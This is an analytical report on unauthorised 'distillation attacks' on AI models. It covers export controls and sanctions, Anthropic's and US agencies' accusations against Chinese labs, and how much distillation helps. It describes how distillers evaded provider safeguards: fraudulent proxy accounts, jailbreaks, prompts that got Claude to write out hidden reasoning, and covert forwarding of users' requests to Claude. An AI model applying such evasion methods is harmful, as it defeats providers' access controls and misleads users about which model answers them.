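# Export Controls and Sanctions Against Unauthorised Distillation of AI Models

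## What is unauthorised distillation, and why is it an export control question?

Distillation is a method of training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers routinely use it on their own models, mostly to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms or access rules of the company providing the teacher. American companies and officials often call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack".

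In 2026 unauthorised distillation became a dispute between governments. In February the US developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). A White House memo made a similar accusation in April (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Associated Press), and three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on 8 September (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). The next day China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation as a neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times). The American advisory also describes distillation as legitimate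 and useful in research, so the dispute is mainly about who may distil whose model, and by what means.

### How distillation works

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the process in symbols. The teacher T answers each query qᵢ with a response rᵢ = T(qᵢ). After n queries the developer has a dataset D of pairs (qᵢ, rᵢ), and the student is the model that Train(D) produces. Much of the skill is in choosing the queries and cleaning the pairs.

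The developer first picks a skill the student lacks, such as coding, and writes prompts that require it. Anthropic published an approximation of one such prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might send a prompt like this once, but Anthropic says it saw variations tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

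A program then sends the prompts through the provider's API, the interface that lets software submit prompts to a model and receive its answers. Providers count suspected distillation in exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and its answer. The reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, is often the most valuable thing to collect because a student model can learn from it how to work through a problem as well as what the result should be. Many US developers hide these traces for that reason. Anthropic describes one way around this, in which prompts asked its model, Claude, to write out step by step the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

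Next the developer removes duplicates, errors and weak answers from the collection. Finally it trains the student to imitate the remaining answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

In some variants of distillation, the student never imitates the teacher's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts hard problems and receives a reward for solving them, so something has to judge the attempts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, explains that checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a program still works after translation into another programming language takes a very capable model. A developer can use the stronger model as the judge, and can also use it to clean data from other sources. A definition of distillation that covered only copied answers would miss both uses.

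A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes a small example of distillation. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Once they had the answers, they could reuse them without querying OpenAI's models again.

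People sometimes exaggerate how cheap distillation can be. *DistillGuard* (2026), a paper on technical defences, describes replicating a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. That is probably more accurate for the small research models the paper cites, such as Stanford's Alpaca, than for a commercial rival to Claude. Anthropic's February accusation concerned over 16 million exchanges, which would have been unnecessary if a few thousand were enough.

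### Copying weights, and distilling with permission

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Someone who steals the file containing them has the whole model and can modify it or run it without restriction. For today's leading models, that file is probably several terabytes, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but the developer still needs its own base model, computing power and engineers. Distillation is capability extraction, which means gaining some of a model's abilities by querying it, without copying its weights.

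The difference also matters for protecting models. US developers have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal employees, but as CNAS points out, these measures do not stop distillers, who need only the same access to the model as a customer.

Plenty of distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Black Forest Labs distilled its image generators into smaller versions that anyone can download. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. Academics also distil commercial models in their research, which Toner says the industry largely accepts if they aren't building a competing product.

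Whether distillation is unauthorised therefore depends on permission, which can't be determined from the technique itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms bar training a competing system without its consent. The Reuters story in Khaleej Times states that distillation is not illegal. It also reports, citing one person familiar with the discussions, that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

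### What a proxy account hides

Providers restrict access by country, ownership and use. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to subsidiaries of Chinese companies elsewhere, so a Chinese-owned firm does not become eligible by moving its office to Singapore. Anthropic's terms also prohibit certain uses by eligible customers.

A proxy account, which conceals who is really using the service, gets around all three restrictions. Suppose a developer in Beijing buys access from a reseller. The request reaches the American provider from a server in, say, Hong Kong, under someone else's name and payment card. The provider cannot see the developer's country or owner. It does see the prompt, but a single prompt rarely reveals its purpose, and the reseller can spread a large collection effort over many accounts. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts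 at the same time and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

CNAS, which argues for tough measures, acknowledges that the resellers serve a wide range of Chinese customers, including people who only want help with coding, translation or drafting. A proxy account by itself is therefore weak evidence of distillation, though it is good evidence that someone has evaded an access rule.

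The account also matters legally, because export restrictions and sanctions often depend on who the customer is. A provider that does not know it is serving a restricted company cannot refuse to serve it.

### The legal instruments

The **Export Administration Regulations (EAR)** are the main US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and issues licences. According to *U.S. Export Controls*, the department's guide for exporters, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States, so they bind a foreign company that re-exports it as well as the original exporter. They also restrict some activities of US persons, such as supporting foreign military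 intelligence. Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to limit China's access to advanced computing chips and to the machines that make them.

**Entity List.** BIS can add a foreign party to this list, after which nobody may supply it with items subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS needs reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The licence requirement generally covers even low-technology goods that would otherwise ship freely. It applies to suppliers, and listing does not freeze the party's money. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary and Megaspeed, a cloud company it had been investigating over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked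 to Nvidia scandal* reports that Megaspeed now needs approval to obtain US exports and will probably not get it. Alibaba calls its subsidiary's listing an error.

**Foreign direct product rule.** Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of US technology or software, or that come from a plant that is itself such a product. It binds the foreign maker or seller. One of its several versions applies only to Entity List companies marked with Footnote 4, which BIS left off Megaspeed's entry. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the former White House official Chris McGuire argues that without this mark the listing will hardly affect the company's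 ability to buy Nvidia processors. The article disagrees because another version of the rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. On that reading, the listing still matters because BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence.

**Blocking sanctions.** Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and authorise the Treasury to act against those responsible. Blocking freezes a party's property within US jurisdiction and bars US persons from dealing with it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours such sanctions, notes that they extend automatically to any company at least half owned by a blocked party. The sanctions directly bind US persons and people on US territory, and an order can threaten sanctions against foreign firms that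 materially support a blocked party. CNAS also proposes a milder form, which would bar US companies from selling model access to a named developer but would not freeze its assets. Both forms can cover services as readily as goods, unlike the EAR.

### Goods cross a border, answers leave through a service

Chip controls apply to goods that are physically shipped. A server bound for Shenzhen has an exporter, a consignee and a customs record, and BIS officials may ask to inspect it after it arrives. When a customer in Shenzhen queries an American model, there is no shipment to license, because the model stays in its data centre and the customer receives a few paragraphs of text through a service sold worldwide.

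BIS long said in its guidance on cloud computing that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that the bureau took the same view of answering prompts through an API, though lawyers can argue about whether the answers count as technology.

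A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if that centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS now treats remote use as a form of diversion that can matter as much as a physical shipment, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). However, the chip still triggers the licence requirement. The same rule deleted a January 2025 control on exporting the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so in that respect the EAR now cover less of the model itself than they did on paper a year earlier.

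The gap matters because the chip controls exist to preserve an American lead in computing power, and a teacher model's answers are partly a product of that power. A Chinese developer who collects them gets some of the benefit of the chips without having them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy paper that favours government intervention, calls this a partial circumvention, and "partial" seems right. Anthropic, which supports the chip controls and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, says that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, says that stopping distillation mostly affects post-training, the refinement of an existing model, while limits on computing power affect the large initial training runs.

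### Three different objections

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July 2026 of sanctions and Entity List designations for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks that cross the line into IP theft". His warning combines a complaint about deception, a complaint about property and a set of national security penalties. These differ in what an accuser would have to prove and what would remedy the harm.

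One objection to unauthorised distillation is that it involves **breach of contract or fraud**, because the customer broke the terms it agreed to or lied to get access. A provider can close the account and sue. False credentials make this more serious, and CNAS thinks their use may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access under US law. Enforcement is difficult when the customer is abroad. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models in December 2024, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Still, this objection is the easiest to meet, because the developer only has to use honest accounts and keep to the terms. It applies equally to an American start-up that trains a rival product on Claude's answers.

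**Loss of intellectual property.** For this claim, the provider has to show that it owned something and that the distiller took it. Toner says that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The Just Security article supports penalties but calls it a novel question whether model outputs qualify as trade secrets, so it does not recommend starting with a 2022 law that punishes trade secret theft. It also concedes that critics can point out that US developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. If the claim holds, the usual remedies are damages, court orders and, in grave cases, prosecution. According to a US official cited by Reuters, Chinese officials said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where conduct amounted to IP theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

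**Harm to national security.** Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and that Chinese developers can pass the capabilities on to military and intelligence services. The Entity List and IEEPA fit this complaint because they address risk to the United States, regardless of who owns the outputs. But this is the hardest complaint for an accused company to answer. A Chinese developer that bought access openly, with the provider's consent, would have broken no contract and stolen no secret, yet an official worried about the Chinese military would be just as worried. A promise to stop using proxy accounts would not satisfy that official unless it also limited what the developer could do with the outputs.

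## What have Chinese developers been accused of, and on what evidence?

By mid-September 2026, Anthropic and three US security agencies had between them accused eight named Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The credibility of its claims therefore depends largely on how it worked out who was behind the accounts.

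### The February disclosures

Accusations go back at least to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had built its model on knowledge distilled from OpenAI's, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In February 2026 three American developers supplied details. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, said on 23 February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were responsible for more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent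 accounts.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the company that Sacks and OpenAI had singled out, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1%. DeepSeek may have gained more than that share suggests. Some of its prompts had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide for use in reinforcement learning. Others asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer away from those subjects.

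Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made its traffic harder to recognise as one campaign. It collected examples of coding, data analysis and operating a computer on a user's behalf, and later tried to collect reasoning traces. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day of its release, so the speed of the switch is weak evidence, and the case depends on the content of the prompts and the false accounts.

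None of the three companies had answered publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered the disclosure, and none had replied to journalists' questions.

### The accusations move to Washington

The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the memo described campaigns that used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Kratsios blamed foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A State Department cable then asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. TechRadar reports that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the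 same three companies Anthropic had named in February.

Anthropic next accused a much bigger company, Alibaba, in a letter sent on 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, citing Reuters, identifies them as the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee. The letter blamed operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By those figures, one company made well over 16 million exchanges in 45 days, the total that in February Anthropic had attributed to three companies.

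In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it claims is on a par with leading Western models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Critics immediately accused Moonshot of distilling those models to achieve this, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A model's quality is poor evidence of distillation, because a capable developer could produce a good model without it. Anthropic published more relevant evidence in September, when it gave figures for Moonshot's use of Claude from May to July.

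On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory and listed the American models each had allegedly distilled. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs, saying it left out the cost of data the company had obtained through distillation.

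In their advisory, the agencies made a much weaker accusation against Beijing than against the six companies, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them, and that even the awareness is only "likely".

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The Ministry of Commerce, which defended distillation as a neutral technique the next day, also called the American claims "legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This legal objection does not address whether the companies used false accounts, a factual question the companies are best placed to answer.

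### Anthropic's September count

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, two days after the advisory. The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its February disclosure. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (which trades as Z.ai outside China), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Five of these also appear in the agencies' advisory. The table combines the advisory's allegations, as The Next Web reports them, with the counts that EconoTimes gives for five of the seven laboratories Anthropic accused. The daily averages are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

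| Developer | US agencies' allegation, 8 September | Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for Kimi from mid-2025 | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
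| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning traces and reinforcement learning data | Accused, but not among the five counts | – |
| SenseTime | – | Accused, but not among the five counts | – |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | – | – |

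The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. This total is only a rough guide to scale because the counts cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months. DeepSeek's total is small compared with Alibaba's, for instance, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Adding the 28.8 million exchanges from the June letter would also count some exchanges twice, since both Alibaba figures cover May and the first days of June. The agencies' figures are even harder to compare with Anthropic's because they are partly in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate, and one exchange can contain a handful of tokens or many thousands.

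Comparing Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba is more informative. If the June letter counted everything up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after that date, at an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the letter. One explanation is that Alibaba's use of Claude more than tripled around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, which would mean that public accusation did very little to deter the company. The other is that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba older traffic that it had previously missed, which would mean that Anthropic's counts can change a lot when it reviews them.

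Anthropic has also given different figures for the number of accounts. In June it reported almost 25,000. In September it described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second of unstated size, and said that traffic had peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These figures are compatible if the second pool was very large or if the operators kept replacing banned accounts, but Anthropic's description of the campaign does not explain the difference.

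### What the companies allegedly did with Claude

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its final answer. They saved the results, converted them into data for supervised fine-tuning and used them to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen. The requests concentrated on software engineering, long tasks that a model carries out alone, and the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude, without authorisation, as a research assistant to help build its training infrastructure and design new models. That last use isn't distillation, but the same proxy accounts made it possible.

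Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' Kimi requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the exchanges for training. Infobae reports that Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with requests from people who used its models through third-party tools, including Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code. Anthropic also says Xiaomi fed conversations between its MiMo model and MiMo's users into Claude.

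Some of the forwarded conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people writing in at least a dozen languages. Many came through services that route requests to different models and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic thinks the forwarding probably broke privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms, but it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

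Zhipu's campaign was smaller and more specialised. Infobae reports that the company rotated 273 accounts to collect and clean reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8, making 770,609 exchanges in ten days. It had first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced generally available model, but gave up because the defences were harder to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If that is right, provider defences can at least influence which model a distiller targets.

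### How Anthropic identified them

Few, if any, of these companies would have appeared in Anthropic's customer records under their own names, because they reached Claude through resellers of proxy accounts, or "transfer stations", which often rely on stolen payment cards and access credentials. Anthropic says the resellers often save exchanges with Claude and sell those too, without telling the users. A laboratory could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt itself.

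To attribute a campaign, Anthropic first has to show that many accounts belong together. For DeepSeek, it cited identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and timing so closely coordinated that the accounts seemed to be dividing up one workload. It also compares network addresses, which indicate where requests come from. But a reseller's accounts often share addresses and payment cards even when their customers are unrelated, so this evidence can identify the reseller without identifying the customer. For example, Anthropic found that accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

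The prompts are more useful for separating one customer's traffic from everyone else's. Exame reports that the Alibaba accounts all used one fixed instruction, which led Anthropic to conclude that they belonged to a single coordinated effort. Unrelated customers of a reseller would be very unlikely to all send the same unusual text with every request.

To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. In February Anthropic said it had used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with signs of shared infrastructure and found that the campaign's timing fitted the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on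 their own platforms. Anthropic claims high confidence in each attribution.

Metadata that leads to a named employee is good evidence that the employee used Claude, but weaker evidence that the employer ran the whole campaign. Chinese engineers also buy access from resellers for their own coding, and their metadata would appear in the same pools. To rule out private use, Anthropic would need to show that such metadata appeared across most of the traffic, or that the same people wrote the repeated prompts. It may well have done so internally. Private use is also unlikely to explain the whole campaign, because 13 million exchanges is far more than personal coding would require.

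Providers have the most difficulty establishing what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic can see the requests and its own replies, but not Alibaba's training runs. Yet it says without qualification that the transcripts helped train three versions of Qwen, and its account of the campaign does not explain how it knows. Alibaba's engineers may have revealed some of their plans by asking Claude for help with the training system itself, but this is a guess. Without evidence of that kind, the claim about Qwen is an inference from the form of the prompts and the timing.

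### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published totals, a few approximate prompts and general descriptions of its methods. It has not published the logs, the account details or the metadata that link the traffic to particular companies. Withholding these is reasonable, because the logs contain other people's conversations and a detailed explanation of how Anthropic caught one distiller would help others avoid detection.

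Still, Anthropic could probably publish more than it has. In the same September report, it lists the internet domains and a network address used by the operators of a network of fraudulent dating apps, so that other companies can search their own records. Its account of the Alibaba campaign has no such list. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Some outsiders have therefore seen more of the evidence than the public has, but they are mostly Anthropic's partners and the US government.

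This also affects how much weight to give the September advisory. The three security agencies behind it have sources that no company has, and they covered models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Claude. But Anthropic had been passing its findings to the authorities for months, and some of the agencies' claims about Claude may have come from those findings. When the agencies and Anthropic name the same company, their findings may therefore not be fully independent.

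The allegation about forwarded requests is the easiest for a third party to test. Model-routing services keep records of what they sent to Kimi or DeepSeek and what came back, and their customers may have kept the answers. If Anthropic gave an independent examiner a sample of the forwarded requests, the examiner could look for them in the routers' records. A dishonest routing service could conceivably have switched the models itself, although it would normally have little reason to swap a cheap model for a more expensive one.

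Anthropic is also an interested party. Its February disclosure was partly an argument for chip controls. Anthropic wrote that much of the progress of Chinese laboratories depends on capabilities taken from American models, and that people mistake this progress for proof that the controls have failed. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out this link between the accusations and export policy. Chinese models also compete with Claude on price, so measures against their makers would help Anthropic commercially. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that by late June the company was asking the government for protection against Alibaba, while investors considered how well it could defend its position ahead of a share listing.

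These interests partly conflict. A company about to sell shares gains from the sympathy of Congress, but it has little to gain from telling investors that a competitor made 151 million exchanges with its best product through fake accounts. Inventing the campaigns would also be risky, because cloud providers, other laboratories and the government hold overlapping records. It is more plausible that Anthropic overcounts in unclear cases, for example by attributing all of a reseller's traffic to the reseller's best-known customer. Outsiders cannot tell from the published totals whether it has done this.

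### What Chinese papers and patents show

For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 publicly available Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers had American models answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Chinese companies then built software to automate collecting the output and hired specialists to prepare it for training.

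In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers also described having two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, write training examples in languages other than Chinese. They polished and graded the results, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond to Reuters.

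A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a shortage of computing power makes reusing expensive answers from American models appealing to Chinese teams. The motive is plausible, and the papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of American ones.

But the papers are not proof of fraud. A statement that researchers used GPT-4o does not show whether they bought access under their own names, went through a reseller or had OpenAI's permission. Alibaba's project may have broken OpenAI's terms, but breaking a contract openly is different from using a false identity, and researchers who publish their method presumably did not think they had much to hide. The quantities also differ. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project that used OpenAI's o1 ended up with 10,750 training examples, while Anthropic says Alibaba's accounts sometimes made nearly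 3 million exchanges in a day. The papers do not clear Alibaba either, because a company that distils openly in its research could also be distilling covertly for its commercial models.

The article does not explain how Reuters selected the 300 records, so they show that the practice exists in many places but not how common it is. The article describes distillation as prevalent elsewhere but does not compare the records with a similar set of American or European papers, so it's hard to know how unusual the Chinese researchers' behaviour was.

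The government documents are fairly consistent with the agencies' cautious wording about Beijing. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation for industrial purposes, and Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that need less computing power. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. A government that promotes distillation in general could easily know that some companies distil American models without having told them to, and it would have a reason not to investigate how they got access.

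## How much does distillation help, and does it weaken chip controls?

Anthropic's counts measure how much Chinese developers collected, but they are a poor guide to how much their models improved. Public evidence suggests that distillation can cut the computing power needed to match an existing model severalfold. The developer still needs a strong base model (one already trained on trillions of tokens of general text) and enough chips to train it further.

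### What a student learns from answers

Style is the easiest thing for a student model to pick up from its teacher. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the student learns clusters of words that recur in the teacher's answers. He thinks this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

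Transcripts of reasoning, coding and tool use are especially useful for distillation. When the teacher runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the code, the transcript gives the student a procedure to imitate. In February 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at this sort of work, although he expected its lead to shrink within months. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer starts work on a subject where its models are weak, such as the advanced physics in the CritPt benchmark. The developer can use the teacher's answers as a first training set, but most of the work comes afterwards.

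Some of the clearest public measurements of how much distillation helps come from DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model, R1, into smaller models in January 2025. According to the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen and Llama on 800,000 samples using only supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the distilled Qwen models' scores on AIME (a difficult school mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

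| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of that size. The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but just over a third of it on AIME, so a developer can make distillation look better or worse by choosing the test. The table also omits the Qwen models' scores before distillation, when they could already do some of this mathematics.

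Accounts differ on what these students learned from. Epoch AI says they had access to R1's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial API customers can't get. The Vector Institute describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated examples. The second account fits better with a dataset of 800,000 samples and would make the result more relevant to the Chinese campaigns. However, DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning traces, which American providers often hide.

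### What the developer still has to do itself

R1 didn't learn to reason mainly by imitation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded each attempt for a correct answer in the right format. The training method then compared each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

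Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is how much better or worse that attempt did than the group. Training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This took 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and the model could write tens of thousands of tokens in a single attempt. A teacher can't supply these attempts, because the method works by correcting what the student produces. Interconnects points out that generating them accounts for most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. A developer can use Claude to grade the attempts or write some starting examples, but must generate the attempts on its own chips.

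DeepSeek's researchers say that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek has as much of a stake in this question as Anthropic, and its base model could have absorbed other models' answers from the web. Still, R1's reinforcement learning method needs only problems with checkable answers, so this kind of gain does not require a teacher model. Smaller models may benefit more from a teacher. DeepSeek reported that Qwen2.5-32B improved more from training on R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning.

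The base model is the other large expense. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) used to train V3, the model underlying R1. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, about 96%. Post-training, which included distilling reasoning from DeepSeek's own R1 series, took 5,000 hours, or less than 0.2%. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments, and US agencies dispute the cost estimate that DeepSeek derived from them. Even so, the proportions indicate that distillation took very little of the student's training compute and did not replace the pretraining that took most of it.

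### How much data is 16 million exchanges?

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. It is illustrative, because it assumes that each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation contained 2,000 tokens of output:

16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so the collected answers would amount to about 0.2% of that set. But 16 million exchanges is 20 times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, reports that the corresponding stage of R1's own training also used about 800,000 samples.

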